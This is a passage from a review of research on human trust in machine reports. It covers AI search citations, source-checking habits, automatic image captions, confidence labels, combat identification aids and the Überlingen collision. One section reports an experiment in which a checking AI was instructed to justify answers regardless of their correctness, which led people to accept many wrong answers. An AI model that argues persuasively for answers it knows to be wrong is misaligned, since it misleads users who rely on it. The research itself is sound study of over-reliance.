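A larger experiment gives better evidence that worthless references raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. The nine questions covered subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. References raised trust by about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. However, references significantly raised trust on only three of the nine questions. Participants also trusted the same text less when they believed AI had produced it than when they believed it came from ordinary search.

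People also seem to favour citations when they want to know the answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from users who compared two anonymous answers to their own questions. Answers with more citations tended to win. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with users' preference for an answer almost as strongly (a coefficient of 0.273) as supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, so the citations may not have caused the votes.

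Researchers judging scientific answers were harder to impress. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 choices between pairs of AI answers by researchers who had access to the cited sources. Answers that drew on a wider range of sources were chosen slightly more often. For a given range, an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen. In a second set of 169 choices, experts penalised answers whose citation numbers did not match the reference list, a fault that readers can see without opening a source. The researchers differed from the previous group in expertise, subject and access to sources, so it is unclear which of these explains their response.

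People can reasonably trust an answer more because it includes a link, even if they haven't opened it, when the system's answers are right more often with citations than without. But the link is weak evidence if many citations are bad. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that 30.6% of the citations it examined distorted their sources.

### Whether checking lowers trust or doubters check more

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over its number. The researchers counted this as checking, although it is much less than reading the page. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and 83 of 197 people checked at least once. Participants had less trust in the answers they checked than in the others.

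Participants who checked a citation may have trusted the answer less because the address was unconvincing, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. The researchers did not randomly assign who would check, so the correlation between checking and lower trust fits both explanations. Participants' ratings of later answers did not fall after a check, even when the citation was random, which suggests that checking did no lasting damage to trust. Seeing an irrelevant address could still have lowered trust in that one answer.

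Yazan and colleagues provide better evidence that doubters check more. They used a browser extension to record which pages participants opened. Eighty-two people consulted sources other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 never did. People were more likely to consult such sources if they trusted chatbots less or thought the question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot was actually right made no detectable difference to how likely they were to check.

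The researchers asked about trust after the task, when some participants may already have lost it by catching the chatbot's mistakes. But many people looked elsewhere from the first question onwards, more likely because they already had doubts or had a general habit of checking.

Checking did not reliably help either, as opening more ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources were confusing or conflicting, so this result may not apply to simpler facts.

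People open links for reasons other than doubt. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who trusted AI answers more clicked more often but spent less time on each task. Some may have clicked out of interest. To separate the two explanations, researchers could require a random half of participants to open the sources and compare their trust with that of the other half.

### How often people open the sources

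The best evidence about everyday behaviour comes from browsing records. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. People clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with an Overview and 16% without. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for features of the search, such as its length and whether it was a question. But Google does not show Overviews at random, so other differences between the searches may explain part of the gaps.

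The 1% may be slightly too low. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited sources, and they collected the search pages in April, by which time some Overviews may have changed. The figure also does not measure whether people believed what they read, since someone might ignore an Overview, already know the answer, or check it by clicking on an ordinary search result.

Laboratory studies can ask people what they think of an answer, but the setting may change how they behave. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 undergraduates used nine chatbots to answer set questions and judged the accuracy of the answers. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over and clicking on references, at only about 22% and 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Because the students were told to judge accuracy, they had more reason to check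 references than most users do, but they had little to lose from a wrong answer. With only 12 participants, the study is weak evidence about people in general.

People sound more careful when they describe their own habits. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. About 95% said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. This is consistent with the browsing data, because someone who checks one answer in a hundred also checks some of the time.

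### Captions that do not fit the context

Someone who cannot see a picture may still notice that its description is odd. *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) studied what blind people do when this happens. The researchers gave six blind Twitter users 14 posts with automatic captions and warned them that the captions could contain mistakes. Four of the captions were completely wrong.

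A post by Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". Its caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night, but the picture showed Clinton walking onto a stage. One participant reasoned that the post would make sense if the skateboarder was an older man. She said she would probably have shared this one, although she had told the researchers that she always asked her daughter about a picture before sharing it. Another post asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. Its picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's *David*, but the caption described a person with a tennis racquet, and a participant suggested that the tennis player might be gay.

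The participants used context sensibly, since a surprising caption can be true and an extra detail can explain it. But they gave too little weight to the possibility that the caption was wrong.

MacLeod and colleagues then tested whether wording could change this, in an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people. Some captions stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") and others the chance of error ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat"). Two more versions expressed the same confidence in words instead of numbers.

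When a caption did not fit the post, people trusted it less if its wording stressed error (an average of 1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0) and found it less helpful for understanding the picture (3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8). When a caption did fit, the same wording made it seem slightly more helpful (4.0, compared with 3.8). The wording therefore made people slightly more selective, without detectably changing their overall trust in the captions. It made no difference whether the captions used numbers or words.

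A caption that fits the context can still be wrong. On a post inviting people to share wildlife photographs, the caption described a bear swimming, but the picture showed two otters. A reader who judged captions by how well they fit the context would have accepted it. The system's confidence could also mislead, since it gave a 98% chance that a picture of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse.

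Later work suggests that people still explain away errors in descriptions from current systems. Participants in Sakib and colleagues' study, for example, blamed their own photography. In Chen and colleagues' study, comparing several models helped people notice more errors. Neither study tested wording that stresses error, so it is unclear whether such wording would work as well with the longer, more fluent descriptions people now receive.

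### Full text, passages or an explanation

When people can check a report, the help they receive affects which mistakes they catch. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI model had apparently extracted from three articles about endangered animals. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third read another model's explanation of the answer.

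| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, which might suggest that the explanation saved time at no cost. But the explanation group accepted many more answers, although the AI was equally accurate for everyone. The table contains enough information to estimate how many wrong answers each group accepted. Let a be the share of answers accepted, c the share of correct judgments, and r and w the shares of right and wrong answers accepted:

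a = 0.7r + 0.3w

c = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

w = (a − c + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group, w is about 0.6, so people caught only about 40% of the wrong answers. With the full article they caught about 74%, and with the passages 81%. People accepted right answers about 98% of the time with the explanation, compared with 91% with the article and 84% with the passages. The explanation therefore reduced under-reliance but greatly increased over-reliance, and these effects nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy.

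How useful an aid appears also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, those with the explanation would have judged about 95% of answers correctly, compared with 84% for those with passages. But those with the explanation would still have missed 60% of the errors. The share of errors caught is therefore a better measure than overall accuracy for catching rare but serious mistakes.

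Irons and colleagues told participants in the explanation group that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes pointed out the error anyway. A model that tried to find mistakes might have helped more, so the experiment is better evidence of the danger of persuasive explanations than of what an honest checker could do.

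People given the passages also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough evidence. For answers that combined several facts, people were most accurate with the full article, although the difference from the passages was not statistically significant. The researchers excluded people who rarely opened the material, so the results apply to people who look at the evidence, which most users seldom do.

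### Labels for confidence and sources

Warren and colleagues tested several kinds of labels on chatbot answers in an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with no label, a high or low confidence rating, or icons for its sources.

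Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence rating, high confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, about the same as the difference between right and wrong answers. No kind of label made answers seem significantly more accurate than another kind or than no label. The type of label slightly affected trust, but only until participants learned whether the answer was right.

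Warren and colleagues gave high and low confidence ratings to right and wrong answers alike, so the ratings contained no information about which answers were right. The small effects they found therefore do not show that confidence ratings are useless, and a system whose confidence matched its accuracy might help people more. The experiment measured opinions of a screenshot, so it does not show whether ratings save time or lead people to follow fewer wrong answers.

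A warning can also lower trust in an answer's reliable parts. Li and Aral tested coloured highlighting that showed how certain the AI was about parts of an answer. Highlighting only the uncertain parts lowered trust the most, but trust also fell when green marked the high-certainty parts. They measured trust in the whole answer, so people may still have learned which parts to doubt.

People interpret confidence ratings differently. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she would not need to.

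## Reliance on machine reports under time pressure

Under a deadline, people cannot check evidence that takes longer to examine than the time left. A braking driver, for example, has no time to look through camera frames. More time would solve that problem, but it would not help a soldier whose device gets no reply from a distant figure and who has no way to find out why. Experiments with hidden data therefore test how people interpret a report they cannot check, while experiments on haste test which checks they skip. Real emergencies often combine hidden data with time pressure.

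### What "unknown" means on a combat identification device

Combat identification means working out whether a target is a friend, an enemy or neutral. An identify-friend-foe device sends a coded signal to the target. If the target carries a working transponder, a radio unit that answers automatically, the device reports "friend". If no answer comes, it reports "unknown" or leaves a light off. Bryant and Smith (2011) point out in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* that a target that does not answer may be an enemy, a neutral party or a friend without a working transponder.

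"Friend" is strong evidence as long as the enemy cannot forge the reply. The meaning of "unknown" depends on who is in the area and how many friendly transponders work. Let f, n and e be the shares of friends, neutrals and enemies among the targets, and r the share of friends whose transponders answer. If neutrals and enemies never answer, Bayes' rule gives:

P(enemy given "unknown") = e / [e + n + (1 − r)f]

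Suppose 90% of friends answer. The table shows what happens with 100 targets in two different places.

| | Mostly friends | Mostly enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Friends, neutrals and enemies | 70, 10 and 20 | 20, 10 and 70 |
| Targets reported as "unknown" | 7 + 10 + 20 = 37 | 2 + 10 + 70 = 82 |
| Chance that an "unknown" is an enemy | 54% | 85% |
| Chance that an "unknown" is a friend | 19% | 2% |

The device works equally well in both places, but in the first, nearly half of the "unknown" targets are people the soldier must not shoot. If only 60% of friendly transponders answered there, the chance that an "unknown" target was an enemy would fall to 34%, and the chance that it was a friend would rise to 48%. A soldier who does not know how often friendly transponders fail cannot tell from the device how likely an "unknown" target is to be an enemy.

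### Whether telling people the reliability helps

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether people take an automated aid's reliability into account. Twenty-four participants identified targets in a simulation, with and without an aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half of the participants what it was. Those participants adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than the others did as the reliability changed. In experiments with other tasks, disclosing a machine's reliability has sometimes, but not always, led people to rely on it correctly.

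Willingness to shoot is different from the ability to tell friends from enemies, which researchers often measure as:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

H is the share of enemies that a participant shoots, FA is the share of friends they shoot, and z converts each share into standard deviations. Someone who shoots 95% of enemies and 5% of friends scores about 3.3. Someone who shoots 99% of enemies and 17% of friends gets the same score, because they are just as good at telling enemies from friends but much more willing to shoot.

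*Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) reports an experiment in which some of the features that distinguished friends from enemies were unreliable. Participants could still tell the two apart equally well, but they became slightly readier to fire when enemies had uncertain features and much more reluctant when friends did.

The same researchers' 2011 report describes two experiments with decision aids. In the first, 24 volunteers from the research centre and local universities guarded a checkpoint in a computer simulation. Figures walked past one at a time. Friends and enemies differed in their weapons, uniforms, way of walking and whether they were aiming a rifle. Earlier volunteers had been very reluctant to shoot, so the researchers added a story that the enemies were planning to attack an orphanage.

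Each participant did the task three times: without an aid, with an identify-friend-foe device on the rifle, and with a handheld map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. With either aid, participants shot significantly more enemies and fewer friends, and the two aids did not differ significantly. But the rifle device identified every friend, and there were no neutral figures, so an unlit lamp always meant an enemy. The experiment therefore shows the value of a perfect device and does not test how people deal with an ambiguous "unknown".

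In the second experiment, another 24 people completed four rounds, always in the same order. The map was up to date in the first and last rounds and 10 seconds behind in the middle two. The researchers told participants about the delay only before the third round. Participants shot more than 90% of enemies in every round. They shot significantly more friends in both delayed rounds than in the other two, and the warning made no significant difference.

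A likely reason is that a friend who has walked on for 10 seconds is no longer where the map shows a dot, and so looks like an enemy. The delay doesn't affect real enemies this way, because they have no dots. A participant who knows about the delay has reason to trust the map less, but still can't tell from it where the friends are now. The warned round always came second, so practice or habits from the unwarned round could have hidden some effect of the warning. Real tracking systems can be much slower, with typical delays of several minutes, according to Bryant and Smith.

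A live-fire study found a pattern similar to that in simulations, where shooting has no consequences. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), 12 military police soldiers fired rifles at targets while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light and using an identification device that was either 100% or 60% reliable. The device's reliability and the clarity of the goggles both significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the effect of each depended on the other. Neither had a significant effect on how many threats they missed, but with only 12 soldiers, such an effect could easily have gone undetected. Using the device did not slow the soldiers down in practice, which suggests that an aid can be quick enough to use and still be too unreliable to prevent mistakes.

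### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings. Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles.

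The crews had advice from an air traffic controller in Zurich, who watched both aircraft on radar, and from TCAS, a collision-avoidance system on each aircraft. TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how soon each will reach its closest point. At that height, it gives a traffic warning about 48 seconds before that point and an instruction, called a *resolution advisory*, about 35 seconds before it. When both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The system's designers assumed that pilots would start the manoeuvre within five seconds.

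| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS gives a traffic warning in both aircraft |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
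| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller does not notice |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's TCAS instructed the crew to climb just after the controller's first message ended, when the pilot was already pushing the nose down. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out the instruction to climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot questioned the descent, but the controller's second message interrupted the discussion. The copilot spoke up again eight seconds before the collision, but the crew still did not change course.

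The second message seemed to confirm the first, but it came from the same controller, who did not know what TCAS had instructed either crew to do. It was no more independent than a second answer from the same assistant. The controller also told the crew that the Boeing was ahead to their right, when it was to their left, and gave an altitude it had already left. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, so he could not yet see that the Boeing was descending.

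The Tupolev crew had to decide quickly and without seeing all the evidence. They had watched the Boeing on their display for more than a minute and had seen its lights. But in the dark they could not reliably judge its height or direction by eye, and the aircraft were approaching each other at more than 360 metres per second. They also could not see the instruction in the other cockpit. They could have inferred it, because when one crew is told to climb, the other has very likely been told to descend. BFU found that their decision did not take this into account.

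TCAS could reverse its instructions if an encounter changed, but only under certain conditions. One was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction. Both aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate, so they stayed too close in height for a reversal. The Boeing crew followed their instruction correctly and therefore descended alongside the aircraft they were trying to avoid.

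### The conflicting rules and the rule that followed

The Tupolev crew's flight manual gave them no clear rule to follow when the controller and TCAS disagreed. It described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional one, and it listed the response to a TCAS "climb" instruction as a recommendation. But another passage prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS instruction, so a pilot could not have obeyed the whole manual in that situation.

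International rules were no clearer. A technical annex from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned pilots not to manoeuvre against an advisory, but ICAO's operating procedures, which pilots were more likely to consult, let them use their "best judgement" to resolve a conflict. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow TCAS instructions. European guidance gave an advisory priority over a controller's conflicting instruction, but it was not legally binding on either crew.

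The Boeing's operator had told its pilots never to manoeuvre against an advisory, and they had practised responding to one in a simulator. The Tupolev crew had studied the system and passed a test on it, but had no simulator practice. This difference in training makes it harder to attribute the crews' choices to the rules alone. BFU assumes that the Tupolev crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend.

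In October 2002, three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says before, during or after it, unless doing so is too dangerous. In its final report, BFU argued that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere rely on it. Pilots should keep the final decision in principle, but in these encounters they have no better basis for it than the system provides.

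By 2004, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, held that advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. ICAO's current rule is similar, according to OPSGROUP, a flight operations group. Crews must follow an advisory unless a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, prevents it.

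The precedence rule covers only the last 35 seconds before the collision and addresses only part of what went wrong. The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had switched off, without his knowledge, a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his own system but could not reach him by telephone. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, argues that the investigation paid too little attention to how Zurich should have assessed the risks before starting the maintenance.

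### Whether pilots follow the rule

Pilots have not followed the rule consistently, even though it is clear. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?*, a Eurocontrol study of radar data from nine million flight hours, reports that pilots followed only 38% of advisories. In 58% of cases, they did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. The controllers' federation IFATCA puts the share that manoeuvred in the opposite direction at 34%.

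Some of these figures reflect slow or weak responses more than disobedience. A pilot who is told to climb but climbs too gently has not flown the advisory correctly, and an aircraft already descending needs a few seconds to start climbing. When the researchers checked again 12 seconds after each advisory, compliance was much better, but pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. For the plain instructions "climb" and "descend", FlightGlobal reports that compliance never exceeded 30% however long the advisory lasted, and that about half of pilots did not reach the required rate despite a generous margin.

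Other work has put the share of advisories that pilots do not follow at only about 11%, so the result depends heavily on how researchers define and measure a correct response. Radar shows where an aircraft went but not why; the pilots may, for example, have seen the other aircraft and thought the manoeuvre unnecessary. Eurocontrol also acknowledges that its study is "not well placed" to determine directly whether incorrect responses made flying less safe. The fuller report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), found that every day some aircraft fly in European airspace with TCAS out of service, so their crews receive no advisories to follow.

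These studies do not compare pilots who have a precedence rule with pilots who don't, so they cannot show how much the rule has helped. They do show that a rule alone is not enough. One response is to give pilots less to do. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director, the display that guides a pilot's steering, to help crews fly the manoeuvre correctly. Another function reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace.

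### When a rule fixed in advance makes sense

A rule moves the work of weighing evidence to a time when someone can do it properly. Suppose that p is the probability that a warning is right, C is the cost of acting on a false warning, and L is the loss from ignoring a true one. If acting on a true warning prevents the loss, acting is better on average when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

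If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb, pilots should follow any warning that has more than about a 0.1% chance of being right. An engineer in an office has time to work this out, unlike a pilot with five seconds to respond. The exact probability that the warning is right hardly matters, because an unnecessary climb does so little harm compared with a collision.

In combat identification, suppose that shooting a friend or a neutral is three times as bad as failing to shoot an enemy. By the same calculation, shooting is then justified only if the chance that the target is an enemy exceeds 75%. For a target reported as "unknown", that chance is 54% where most targets are friends and 85% where most are enemies. A fixed rule to shoot at every "unknown" would therefore be wrong in the first case, and soldiers may not know which case they are in. A rule to hold fire at every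 "friend" is much safer, because a target reported as "friend" is almost equally likely to be one in either case.

Whether people should follow a machine automatically depends on how reliable it is known to be in the conditions where they will use it, including what it is known to miss. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on aircraft, detects only aircraft with working transponders, so the absence of an alert does not show that no other aircraft is nearby. A rule that pilots must obey its instructions does not justify ignoring anything it has not reported.

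The machine's sensing must also be independent of at least the source it is supposed to overrule. TCAS did not use the controller's radar, so the maintenance in Zurich did not affect it. But each unit relies on the height that the other aircraft reports, and if that height were wrong, the instruction could be wrong too.

Finally, the person needs one clear instruction. TCAS calls out "climb, climb" and marks the required rate in green, so the crew doesn't have to compare probabilities or read an explanation. The rule also has to specify which instruction to follow when instructions conflict. The Tupolev manual gave the ground proximity warning priority over TCAS, but it didn't specify whether TCAS or the controller had priority. When two aircraft meet, both crews also have to follow the same rule, because a manoeuvre that is safe for one crew to make alone can be disastrous if the other crew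 does the same.

General AI assistants meet few of these conditions. For example, a phone app that describes a road to a blind pedestrian might go on describing it after the camera feed has failed. The pedestrian could still sensibly follow a one-sided rule of always stopping when the app warns of a car but never crossing merely because it reports that the road is clear. An unnecessary stop takes a few seconds, whereas crossing on a false report could be fatal.

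### Haste when the evidence is in view

In other experiments, people are short of time but can see all the evidence the AI has. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to examine tissue images and estimate the percentage of tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice.

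The experts gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. This difference is small: if an expert's own estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%, a weighted average of the two rises from 49.6% to 50.8% under time pressure.

Time pressure had no significant main effect on accuracy, but it could still affect accuracy in ways this result would miss. A sample of 28 people is too small to detect a small effect reliably. And if people rely more on advice when rushed, the gains from good advice and the losses from bad advice can cancel out in the average. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it appeared to make their effects worse.

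Rosbach and colleagues have described this kind of experiment in three papers, on automation bias, confirmation bias and anchoring. The papers have the same task and the same number of experts, which strongly suggests a single set of participants, so their agreement should not count as three independent confirmations that time pressure has a particular effect.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Interventions for Both Accuracy and Time in AI-Assisted Human Decision Making*, studied how to help people who have to be both quick and accurate. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens with different kinds of AI assistance. Some kinds saved time but increased over-reliance, while others did the opposite. They found that choosing the kind of assistance to suit each question balanced speed and accuracy better than using one kind throughout. This approach is promising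 where a system's confidence predicts its accuracy, but it would be risky if the system gave wrong answers with high confidence.

Neither experiment tested long, fluent reports like those language models write. These might be especially hard to check under a deadline, because reading them takes up some of the time. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, which had no deadline, a model's explanation was the quickest aid to use but helped least in catching errors. People in a hurry might therefore choose it. An experiment could test this by giving people the same answers and choice of aids, with a time limit for a randomly chosen half of the participants.
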